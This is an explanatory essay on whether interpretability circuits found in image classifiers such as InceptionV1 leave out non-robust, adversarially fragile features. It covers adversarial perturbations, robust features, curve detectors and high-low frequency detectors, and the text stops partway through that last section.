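# Whether circuits found in standard image classifiers miss non-robust computation

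## Image classifiers, circuits and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "fire engine" or "Siberian husky". Through most of the 2010s the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks. Engineers choose the layout of such a network, but a training procedure sets its rules by adjusting millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's labels mostly match the ones people gave to a large set of photographs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the trained network computes from its weights and internal signals. In image classifiers they have found small mechanisms, called circuits, that a person can follow step by step. The published circuits detect things like curves, fur, wheels and dog heads. Other researchers study how a change to the image too small to see can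 make the same network give a wrong label. One explanation is that classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot recognise and a tiny change can disrupt. If that is right, the published circuits may leave out part of the computation.

### From pixels to a label

Most of the early circuits come from a single network. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, but interpretability researchers usually call it InceptionV1. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and assigns it to one of 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some of the classes are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog.

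A convolutional layer slides a small window over its input. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the window by a fixed set of weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU). Applying one set of weights at every position produces a grid of numbers, with high values where the input matches the pattern in the weights. Engineers call this grid a channel, while circuits researchers call it a neuron and its numbers the neuron's activations.

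InceptionV1 has 22 layers and about 6.8 million weights. Its first layer has 64 neurons, which read windows of 7 by 7 pixels. Pooling steps between some layers keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood, which shrinks each neuron's grid of values. The number of neurons grows in later layers. Layer 3b, which contains the best-studied neurons, has 480 of them on a 28-by-28 grid, and the last convolutional layer has 1,024 on a 7-by-7 grid. The network averages each neuron in that last layer over its grid, computes a weighted sum of the averages for each of 1,000 classes, and converts the sums into probabilities. It labels the image with the most probable class.

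Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Many thousands of times, it calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss doesn't specify features such as curves or fur, so the network can learn to use anything that raises the probability of the correct class.

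### Internal features and circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying an image classifier the way a biologist studies tissue, one neuron and one connection at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts this programme among the foundations of present-day mechanistic interpretability. Its two basic objects are internal features and circuits. An internal feature is a property of the image that the network represents as a neuron or, more generally, as a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If h(x) is the list of a layer's activations for the image x, and v is a list of weights, then the feature's reading is v · h(x). For a single neuron, v has a one in one place and zeros elsewhere. A circuit is a set of internal features together with the weights that connect them from layer to layer.

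The standard example is the circuit for curves. Each edge neuron in the earliest layers responds to a change from dark to light at one orientation within a small patch. A line neuron has positive weights from edge neurons of matching orientation, placed one after another, so it responds when several edges line up. Line neurons feed neurons in layer 3a that respond to small, rough curves. Both kinds feed ten curve detectors in layer 3b, each of which responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own orientation.

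The circuit's design is visible in its weights. The weights from a rough-curve neuron to a curve detector of the same orientation form a 5-by-5 grid, in which the large positive weights trace an arc. Neurons for rough curves of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so they suppress the detector's response. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, as Rohin Shah notes in the Alignment Newsletter, but the ten detectors are close to rotated copies of one design, so understanding one explains most of the others. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) understood the circuit well enough to write an approximate copy by hand.

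### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a model answer wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the altered images "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give the image that label. They succeeded on every image they tried. They made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, label a series of ordinary photographs "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

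The direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which left them hardly readable, and the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports a similar result for small photographs. Of 2,000 large random perturbations, 4.15% changed the label of a cat and 0.2% changed the label of an aeroplane. The boundary between two labels seems to be close to the image in a few directions and far from it in nearly all others, and random noise almost never points in one of those few directions.

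Two definitions of a "small" perturbation are common. Let δ be the list of changes to the pixel values. The L2 size of δ is its ordinary length as a vector, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity size is the largest single change. For an InceptionV1 input, an L2 limit of 3 allows an attacker to turn three pixels from black to white and change nothing else, or to shift all 150,528 values by about two brightness steps each. An L-infinity limit of two brightness steps allows the faint overall shift but rules out the three white pixels. Neither limit measures what a person can see, but both are used as proxies for it because they make the mathematics manageable.

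Projected gradient descent, the usual way to search for a perturbation within a limit, computes how the loss would change with each pixel value and moves the values a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step takes the image past the limit, the method moves it to the nearest allowed point. It repeats this process until the loss stops rising.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence around this search. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small. Their version of adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

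min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x with labels y, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of images with projected gradient descent, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their original labels. A model trained this way is called robust, while a standard model is trained only on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the robust model of Mądry and colleagues had 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they ran.

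Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack at a particular perturbation size. Mądry and colleagues started the search for perturbations from as many as 100,000 random points around an image, found nearly the same final loss every time, and conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. They observed this only in the networks they tested, and a stronger attack can still lower a reported robust accuracy.

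### Useful and robustly useful features

The idea of a pattern that predicts well and breaks easily got an exact form from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They work with two classes, so that the label y is either +1 or −1. A feature, for them, is any function f that takes an image and returns a number. They shift and scale each f so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. A feature is useful if

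E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

which means that f tends to be positive on images of one class and negative on images of the other. (If it is the wrong way round, −f is useful instead.) It is robustly useful if

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0,

where Δ(x) is the set of perturbations allowed for the image x. An adversary now picks, for each image separately, the allowed change that does the most damage to f, and the average has to stay positive even so. A useful non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

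A made-up case shows how that can happen. Each of 10,000 pixels contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a shift of 0.02 in the direction of the label. A single pixel barely predicts the label, but when all 10,000 are summed, the shifts add up while most of the noise cancels, and the sign of the sum gives the right label about 98% of the time. Scaled to variance one, the sum has a usefulness of 0.89. An adversary who can change each pixel by up to 0.04 can turn every shift of 0.02 towards the label into a shift of 0.02 away from it. The usefulness then drops to −0.89, and the sum predicts the wrong class as reliably as it used to predict the right one. By contrast, a single mark with the value +1 or −1 that agrees with the label nine times in ten has a usefulness of 0.8, which the same attack only reduces to 0.76.

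Nothing in standard training favors the mark. Ilyas and colleagues point out that only a feature's usefulness matters for lowering the ordinary loss, and in this example the fragile sum is more useful than the mark. Adversarial training changes this, because relying on the sum now reduces accuracy.

Under this definition, robustness depends on the set of allowed perturbations, so with a limit of 0.01 instead of 0.04 the fragile sum would count as robustly useful. Neither test in the definition involves human perception. Ilyas and colleagues also claim that people cannot recognise the non-robust features of real photographs, which needs separate evidence. So does their claim that real photographs contain many such features, which they support with experiments on specially constructed training sets. They accept that some adversarial examples may arise in other ways.

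### Two meanings of "feature"

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" more broadly than researchers who work on circuits do. They count any function of the image, whether or not a network computes it. Olah and colleagues also begin their glossary entry with a function of the input, but then restrict a network's features to directions inside it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered the "any function" definition but found that it did not fit what they meant, since "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. They also did not want to require that people understand a feature, because a network might pick up a real property of the data that nobody has understood yet. They provisionally defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. By that definition, a pattern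 invisible to people could still be an internal feature.

The activation of a neuron or direction is a function of the image, so one can apply the two tests to any internal feature. The results are not always informative, because the tests measure a feature's correlation with the label. Ilyas and colleagues identify the features of a deep network with the activations just before the final weighted sum, but the closely studied curve detectors sit many layers earlier. Curves occur in clocks, bowls and snakes, so a curve detector may have almost no direct correlation with any one class and still be indispensable to later layers.

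A single internal feature can also carry both robust and non-robust signal. For example, a neuron's activation might be the sum of a response to a visible curve and a response to a faint texture, where both help to predict the label but a small perturbation can reverse the texture response. The test classifies the sum as a whole, and the result depends on how far the adversary can move the texture response. Ilyas and colleagues discuss a related case, which they credit to Goh, in which a robust feature is combined with a pattern that is useless for prediction but easy to disturb. The combination counts as useful and non-robust, even though everything predictive in it is robust. They argue that their experiments rule this out for the features they found, but concede that the definition does not.

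Signals can also mix because of how a layer stores its features. A layer with n neurons has at most n directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This causes interference, an unwanted change in the reading of one feature when another is active. If each feature i has strength xᵢ and a direction Wᵢ of length one, the layer's activations are the sum of all the xᵢWᵢ. A reading along Wⱼ then gives xⱼ plus xᵢ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ) from every other active feature i, and these contributions are zero if the directions are perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with five features in two dimensions, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A feature of strength 1 adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and subtracts 0.81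 from the readings of the other two. A ReLU can remove the negative errors, and the positive ones do little harm as long as the features seldom occur together. Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### Two readings of the question

Circuit studies could miss non-robust computation by overlooking whole neurons, directions or pathways, perhaps because these components don't look meaningful to people. Every published description could then be correct while a substantial part of the computation remained undescribed. In InceptionV1, the closely studied curve detectors are ten of the roughly 5,500 neurons in the nine blocks that make up most of the network's depth. To check for such gaps, researchers could search for the overlooked units, or disable the described ones and measure how much accuracy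 remains.

Another concern is that the neurons researchers have described may also respond to things the descriptions omit. Olah and colleagues do not fully exclude a rare second kind of stimulus for the curve detectors, and they mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) hold that the ten neurons have no meaningful secondary function. But they also report that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve can move the activations by several standard deviations, and they call the detectors "fragile and non-robust". A neuron could therefore detect curves in ordinary photographs but respond to other things as well under attack. The natural test is to attack a described neuron directly and trace which weights transmit the effect.

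Both of these possibilities can be true, though evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other, and both are likely to involve the small unexplained weights. A neuron can affect the label only through the layers after it. An overlooked neuron in an early layer will therefore cause an unexplained response in a later neuron that researchers thought they understood, unless its influence bypasses every described neuron on the way.

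## The view that circuits leave out non-robust features

The case for expecting a gap in the published circuits does not start from any particular neuron. It is a general argument about what classifiers learn and how people study them:

1. Standard models use non-robust features to classify images.
2. People cannot recognise these features.
3. Researchers find and name the parts of a circuit by recognising what the parts respond to.
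4. So the named circuits describe only part of what a standard model computes.

Ilyas and colleagues supply the first two steps of the argument and come close to drawing its conclusion. They point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. People who want an explanation they can follow often build in a prior, a preference for results that look sensible to a person. Such priors, they say, "hide" features that are predictive for the model. One method they cite is feature visualization, which optimises an image to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Circuits researchers rely on it heavily.

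In forum discussions among AI safety researchers, critics have raised the same worry about the images used to describe neurons. Simply maximising a neuron's activation tends to produce an image that looks like static, so researchers add constraints until a recognisable picture appears, then use that picture to describe the neuron. The critics ask how anyone knows that the static didn't contain a pattern the network uses. The suspicion is natural, since adversarial perturbations also look like static.

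### How well the premises hold

The evidence that standard models use non-robust features comes mostly from training sets in which only small adversarial perturbations connect the images to their labels. Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers trained on such sets still did well on ordinary photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the experiment on five medical tasks in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026). They altered each training image by at most four brightness steps per pixel until a standard model gave it a randomly chosen label. They then attached that label to the image and trained a new model on the altered images. The new training set would look to a specialist like the old one with the labels scrambled. The new model still reached 59% accuracy on unaltered tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where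 guessing would give 50%.

Visible features may have raised those scores slightly. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robust feature with the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attack that pushes an image towards "cat" raises this feature slightly, but not enough to change its sign. With random labels, the feature is otherwise unrelated to the label, so a new model can learn from the slight rise. They also warn that not every model will necessarily learn the useful non-robust features in the data, because some architectures may be unable to. Applying the premise to InceptionV1 is therefore an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because adversarial perturbations often transfer between architectures. Ilyas and colleagues take this as a sign that different networks learn similar non-robust features.

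The definition of a non-robust feature does not specify whether people can recognise it. A faint weave in cloth, for example, can be visible and easy to name but also easy to erase. Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people could anticipate the labels that networks gave to adversarial images, including altered digits, photographs of objects and pictures resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reanalysed those results and found that agreement between people and networks was low and highly variable. Most of the agreement came from a subset of images in which superficial cues let participants rule out the alternative answers. Agreement was no better than chance for some standard methods of making adversarial images.

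More recently, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reported that even subtle adversarial changes to images affect people. That counts against the idea that human vision is blind to such patterns. It weakens the argument about circuits less, because a pattern can influence someone's judgement without that person being able to describe it, and a researcher who labels neurons has to describe it.

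The premise about how researchers work fits the definitions in *Zoom In*. Olah and colleagues call a feature meaningful if it responds to "an articulable property of the input", such as a curve or a floppy ear. Some of their checks involve looking at optimised images or at the photographs that excite a neuron most. Others depend on the weights and much less on visual judgement. They also found features they did not expect. Neurons now known as high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other, confused them at first. These neurons seem to help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Researchers can therefore recognise concepts that nobody had in mind beforehand, as long as somebody can eventually describe them.

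Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The first two are about patterns in images, while the third is about neurons and weights. A pattern that nobody can see in a photograph might be easy to read in the weights, for example as a sum of many faint edges, each of which an ordinary edge neuron detects. The argument needs a fourth premise, that people can't recognise inside the network what they can't recognise in the image.

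### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who accept the argument draw different conclusions from it. The most modest is that the network computes something that no published circuit describes. Hardly anyone disputes this, given the many small unexplained weights in the curve circuit. The critics who ask about static need not believe anything stronger. They want tools that reveal which non-robust features a network uses and how it uses them, and this request makes sense only if those features can be described.

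Leaving out non-robust features is more serious if they drive much of the network's behaviour, and how much they do may differ between ordinary and attacked images. Engstrom and colleagues argue that a model may do well on standard image datasets without using any information that people would consider meaningful. Even if non-robust features are sufficient, a standard model also has robust ones available, so its reliance on each still has to be measured.

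The boldest version of this view is that human concepts cannot describe the missing part at all. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as models rely on non-robust features, no one should expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to how the model works. Their remedy is to build human priors into the model's training. Their conclusion is slightly weaker than the boldest version. An explanation limited to the concepts people have now would have to leave non-robust features out, but people might acquire new concepts, as Olah and colleagues did with the high-low frequency detectors. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues provide no evidence about that possibility.

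Some AI safety researchers who have reviewed the evidence on adversarial examples think people may never fully understand a non-robust network. They consider it unlikely that features a person can grasp intuitively could completely explain such a network, though they allow that a complete explanation could exist in some other form. They would rather see work on networks that are robust and interpretable by design.

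### A model that an explanation can match without describing

An artificial task makes it possible to calculate how far an explanation and a model can come apart. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, and the earlier example of the fragile sum and the robust mark is a variant of it. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each "image" has one robust input and, in this version, 10,000 weak ones:

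x₁ = y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise

xᵢ = 0.03y + noise with a standard deviation of 1, for each weak input

A classifier could ignore x₁, average the weak inputs and output the sign of the average. Most of the noise cancels, as it does in the fragile sum. The average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the classifier is right about 99.9% of the time. An adversary who shifts every input by 0.06 against the label changes the mean to −0.03y and cuts accuracy to about 0.1%, without changing the sign of x₁.

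Suppose a researcher explains this classifier by saying that it answers with the sign of x₁, the one input that stands out. On clean images, the explanation agrees with the classifier about 95% of the time, even though the classifier gives x₁ a weight of zero. They agree only because both usually match the label. Under the attack, agreement drops to about 5%, because x₁ still usually matches the label but the classifier is now almost always wrong. Flipping only x₁ is a gentler test that would also reveal the mistake, since the explanation implies a new answer every time but the classifier's answer never changes.

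Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, raises a similar concern about transcoders, which are small networks trained to reproduce one layer of a model while keeping few features active at a time. In the toy case, the layer computes the absolute value of each input, and one data point recurs in the training data. The transcoder devotes a feature to that point, although the layer treats it like any other. The transcoder can thus roughly match the layer's outputs on ordinary data by a different mechanism. Olah experiments with penalising differences in how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input, which removes the spurious feature in this case. The same comparison would catch the mistaken explanation of the averaging classifier.

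Circuits researchers read weights, so they would be unlikely to credit x₁ with work it doesn't do. A classifier that uses both kinds of input would be harder for them. The most accurate rule for this task adds up the evidence from every input, in units of log-odds:

answer = sign( 2.94 x₁ + 0.06 × the sum of the weak inputs )

Here 2.94 is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05, and 0.06 is twice the mean of a weak input. This classifier is right on about 99.95% of clean images and 0.5% of attacked ones. The weight on x₁ is almost 50 times as large as any other, so a researcher who followed the largest weights would name x₁ first. Naming x₁ would be correct, since the classifier uses it, but the 10,000 weak inputs together contribute 18 units towards the right answer on an average image, against at most 2.94 from x₁. When x₁ and the weak inputs favour different labels, the classifier's answer matches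 the weak inputs more than 97% of the time. Deleting x₁ would change only about one answer in 800.

Deleting all the weak inputs would still leave the classifier with 95% accuracy, because x₁ usually points to the same label. The classifier therefore loses only five percentage points, even though it relies overwhelmingly on non-robust evidence. Mouton and colleagues found that discouraging non-robust features lowered their medical classifiers' accuracy by between 2% and 12%. These losses don't show that the features play a correspondingly small part in the standard models, because a model can rely heavily on a feature and still lose little accuracy without it. Adversarial training also restricts a model in other ways, which can contribute to the losses.

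No classifier can avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness in this task. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier that misclassifies a share δ of clean images has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ when the adversary can shift each input by 0.06. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack. In 95% of images, the robust input x₁ agrees with the label. After the attack, the weak inputs of such an image look exactly like those of the other class, so the whole image looks like a clean member of that class whose x₁ happens to be wrong. Only 5% of clean images have such a mismatch, but an accurate classifier must get nearly all of them right by going against x₁, and so it gets the attacked image wrong. Because matched images are 19 times as common as mismatched ones, each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.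 Adversarial training produces a model that uses only x₁ and is 95% accurate both on clean images and under attack, and an explanation that names only x₁ would be true of that model.

### From the example to photographs

Tsipras and colleagues chose the numbers in their task to make the conflict between robustness and accuracy as clear as possible. The weak inputs are independent given the label and equally informative, whereas real pixels are neither. The task also has no classifier that is both robust and highly accurate. People might seem to be such a classifier for photographs, but Tsipras and colleagues reply that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle features that people ignore. The worry about circuits doesn't require robustness and high accuracy to be incompatible. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task that a robust classifier could solve perfectly,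 and standard training still produces a non-robust one.

Some evidence suggests that real images contain weak signals of this kind. Tsipras and colleagues trained standard and robust linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely predicted the digit, while the robust one ignored pixels whose correlation with the digit fell below a threshold. Allowing a standard classifier to use more of the weakly predictive pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

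Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, built a comparable feature from photographs of trucks and frogs. Goh, who went on to co-write *Zoom In*, considered features that are weighted sums of pixel values. For these the definition of robust usefulness takes a simple form:

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε × non-robustness

Here ε is the size limit on the perturbation, and non-robustness is the most a perturbation of size one can change the feature. Goh split the photographs into patterns of variation, from coarse to fine. The fine patterns were the least robust, but they were poor predictors, and no single pattern stood out as both useful and fragile. Goh then added up all the patterns below a chosen level of robustness, giving each the sign of its correlation with the label. The sum was useful and fragile, much like the average in the artificial task.

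These linear cases are better evidence that the missing part can matter a great deal than that it lies beyond human concepts. The averaging classifier depends entirely on a non-robust feature, but it can be fully described as averaging the weak inputs. Goh's feature takes only a little longer to describe. Neither description mentions anything one could point to in a picture, such as an ear or a wheel, so a researcher who accepted only descriptions that did would miss both features. In a deep network, weak signals pass through many layers before they reach the label. Later neurons might keep them separate, mix them with responses to curves and fur, or combine them in ways that take far more than a sentence to describe. A linear model cannot show which of these happens.

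## The view that circuits capture what the network computes

Olah and colleagues, who did the early circuits work, spent thousands of hours looking inside a deep network and came to believe that the typical neuron, or in some cases direction, is understandable. They knew that others disagreed, and Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, lists the work of Ilyas and colleagues among the sceptical literature.

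The team deliberately made three strong claims: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect them into circuits that a person can read as algorithms, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. If the first two claims held for every neuron, there would be little room for an undescribed pattern. In 2020 nobody was close to showing that. In his slides, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well (a broader count than the 5,500 in its nine main blocks), with about 80% coverage in the early layers. He conceded in the same slides that no human understands any non-trivial neural network.

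The researchers based their argument on a close study of one family of neurons, the ten curve detectors in layer 3b, rather than a survey of many. They tested the same description of these neurons in seven ways. Every test has weaknesses, but a large mistake would have to go undetected in all seven. They also set a modest standard for success, under which a meaningful feature may be noisy or imperfect, so a curve detector doesn't have to withstand adversarial attacks to qualify.

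### What makes a curve detector fire

Feature visualization of the curve detectors always produces curves, along with some short perpendicular lines whose purpose is unclear. The curves still appear when researchers optimise several images together and reward them for being different. The optimisation starts from random noise, so everything in the final picture is there because it excited the neuron. The picture is therefore evidence of what causes the neuron to fire, not just what correlates with its firing. But it shows only what excites the neuron most, and the constraints on the optimisation may themselves favour recognisable pictures.

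Photographs cover more of the neuron's range. ImageNet images that strongly activate a curve detector contain curves at the expected orientation, while those that moderately activate it tend to contain flatter curves or curves at a slightly different angle. Because photographs contain a lot besides curves, the team also drew curves of varying orientation, radius, colour and fill. Some of these simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its ImageNet average. The detectors tolerated a wide range of radii and most cosmetic changes, but not changes in orientation.

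A neuron might pass that test by responding to any shape that points the right way. The researchers therefore drew angles and rounded them in steps until they became arcs. The peak response rose with each step, as expected if the neuron detects curvature. The detectors also responded weakly to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, which is consistent with detecting curvature because a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius.

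The team also rotated photographs that excite one detector. As that detector's activation fell, the activation of the one tuned to the next orientation rose, as one would expect if the detectors were rotated copies of a single design. However, the ten neurons don't cover the circle evenly. They leave two large gaps and some smaller ones, which the researchers thought were partly filled by "double curve" neurons that respond to two very different orientations.

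In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) examined those gaps with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. In layer 3b, some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations. These new features are directions spread over several neurons, so they are hard to find by inspecting neurons one at a time. One of the double curve neurons split mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature, which shrank when Gorton increased the penalty on using many features.

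Both sides can use this result. Olah had asked whether some features go unnoticed because they are always small parts of many neurons. Gorton found some in the best-studied family of neurons in the network, so every other family may have them too. But the features the original study missed were more curves, and people had no trouble describing them. Gorton presents the work as a very early report and does not try to show systematically that its examples are typical, so it is unclear how many of the autoencoders' other features are as easy to name.

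### Neuron 3b:379 in ordinary photographs

Drawn curves and optimised images are extreme inputs, so the researchers studied one curve detector, neuron 379 in layer 3b, over its whole range of activation. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and it fires (has a value above zero) in about 11% of cases. The researchers sampled images at random from each level of activation. Images with the highest activations contained clear curves at the preferred orientation, and those with weak positive activations contained imperfect curves. Images with activations near zero mostly contained straight lines or no arcs. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

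Many of the photographs that most excite neuron 3b:379 show clocks, so it could be a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied the activation of each neuron in layer 3a by its weight to 3b:379, which gives that neuron's positive or negative contribution. They then generated an image of the patterns behind the largest contributions, and it showed the curves in the photograph.

Nick Cammarata, one of the team, also sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing orientation, and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly each image excited the neuron. The sample included the same number of images from each 100-unit band of activation, so that the rare strong responses were well represented. Strong activations corresponded closely to the images he had labelled as curves. Many images that he had not labelled as curves or imperfect curves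 also excited the neuron, but at lower levels.

How much those images matter depends on how one counts. Strong responses are so rare that a plot of how often each activation occurs hardly shows them. A simple count of images would be dominated by the huge number of weak and zero responses, where the labels are also least reliable. For this reason the team did not report recall, the share of all curves that the neuron catches. It weighted each case by its activation instead:

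share due to curves = E[ a(x) · c(x) ] / E[ a(x) ]

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation after the ReLU, and c(x) is 1 if the image contains a curve or imperfect curve and 0 otherwise. An activation of zero contributes nothing, and an activation of 400 counts four times as much as one of 100. The reasoning is that later layers multiply the activation by their weights, so a larger value affects them more. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's expected activation.

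The researchers consider the measure conservative. Pooling, for example, gives strong responses even more influence than their size suggests. But weak responses are not negligible. The positive activations roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the 63% of responses below average supply 26% of the total and the strongest 5% supply only 20%.

The other 45% comes from images that Cammarata labelled as unrelated or as containing an opposing curve. The team attributes this to a mixture of labelling errors and noise. Looking at hundreds of curves in a row produces afterimages, which made it hard for Cammarata to tell faint curves from illusions. When the researchers generated pictures of the contributions for these images, they found that many contained subtle curves he had missed. They suggest that the neuron is better than a person at finding curves in such cases.

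They may be right, but their evidence is partly circular. The pictures show whatever best excites the 3a neurons that contributed, and the most important of those neurons detect lines and small curves. If a faint texture had activated a small-curve neuron, the picture would probably still show a curve. The 45% could therefore include real curves, random misfires and responses to useful patterns that nobody can see, in unknown proportions. Erasing the supposed faint curve from the photograph and measuring the activation again would test this directly.

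*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) adds a complication by examining images that excite and inhibit 3b:379 at the same time. In some of them, a curve in one place excites the neuron while a curve elsewhere inhibits it. In others, both effects come from the same patch through different 3a neurons, so a heat map of the patch cannot separate them. A modest activation may therefore be the difference between two large contributions, and a single label for the image would miss both.

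### The wiring and a hand-written copy

Test images show only the responses to things that someone thought to test or that happen to occur in the dataset. The weights determine the response to every possible image, so arguments from wiring are especially strong here. Olah and colleagues point to the arcs of positive and negative weights that feed each detector, and the finer details fit as well. When an early neuron's orientation differs slightly from the detector's, its positive weights are often larger on the side of the arc where the two align better.

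The published weights are a slight simplification. InceptionV1 compresses the 3a activations into a smaller set, applies a ReLU, and then applies the 5-by-5 window. The researchers multiply the two sets of weights together and ignore the ReLU between them. More importantly, the argument holds for every image only if it accounts for every weight, but the team explained only the large ones.

The neurons that use the curve detectors provide another check. In the next layer, neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from curve detectors in the arrangement one would expect. One neuron there, 4a:406, looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it also responded to curves at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, which explains the extra responses. A neuron can therefore seem to have a second function only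 because researchers haven't yet found the right description of it. Still, a later neuron that uses the curve signal could also pick up a weaker signal from the same detectors.

The hand-written circuit is the most demanding of the seven arguments. Olah describes a small Python program that sets the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The researchers chose these weights from their understanding of the algorithm rather than copying the natural circuit's roughly 50,000 parameters. *Curve Circuits* compares the two versions on drawn curves and reports that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations. The artificial neurons lack the natural ones' tolerance of different colours and textures.

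*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) concludes from this match that the researchers had correctly broken down the curve detection mechanism. But the comparison shows only that the algorithm they described is enough to detect curves in much the same way as InceptionV1. It cannot show that the original neurons do nothing else, because drawn curves are unlikely to reveal any other function. A copy that left out every small weight would pass this test whether or not those weights mattered for other images.

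Replacing the natural detectors with the copy and measuring accuracy on ImageNet would be more informative. The result should be compared with the accuracy of both the intact network and the network with its curve detectors removed, since a replacement can recover only what removing them loses. Interpretability researchers have said the copy mostly recovers the original performance, but they gave no accuracy figure, and how much a hand-coded version can recover also appears among the field's open problems. A shortfall would not by itself show that the original detectors used patterns humans can't recognise, because the copy's poor handling of colour and texture would also lower accuracy.

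### Features nobody expected

A sceptic could call curves an easy case, because neuroscientists had already found curve-detecting cells in animals and it is easy to guess why a vision system would need them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) addresses the worry that circuits researchers can only understand highly intuitive features. Its example is a family of fifteen neurons in layer 3a that respond where fine detail meets a smooth area.

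The researchers studied these neurons in much the same way as the curve detectors. Photographs that excite them include a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background and the lattice of a microphone. The neurons also fire where the level of detail changes but no object ends, so they are not simply boundary detectors. The researchers also drew patterns with fine stripes on one side and coarse stripes on the other. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

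The weights show how the network builds them. Some neurons in the preceding layer excite a given detector from one side of its window and inhibit it from the other, while a second group does the reverse. The same two groups supply all the detectors, with only the spatial arrangement changing. To confirm this, the researchers approximated the weights into each detector d as the sum of two products:

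W_d(n, p) ≈ H(n) · s_d(p) + L(n) · t_d(p)

Here n is a neuron in the earlier layer and p is a position in the window. The non-negative values H and L describe how strongly each neuron belongs to the two groups. The spatial maps s_d and t_d can be positive or negative. Tests with striped patterns showed that the H group responds to fine detail and the L group to coarse detail, largely regardless of orientation. s_d and t_d are almost exact opposites, so one group excites the detector where the other inhibits it.

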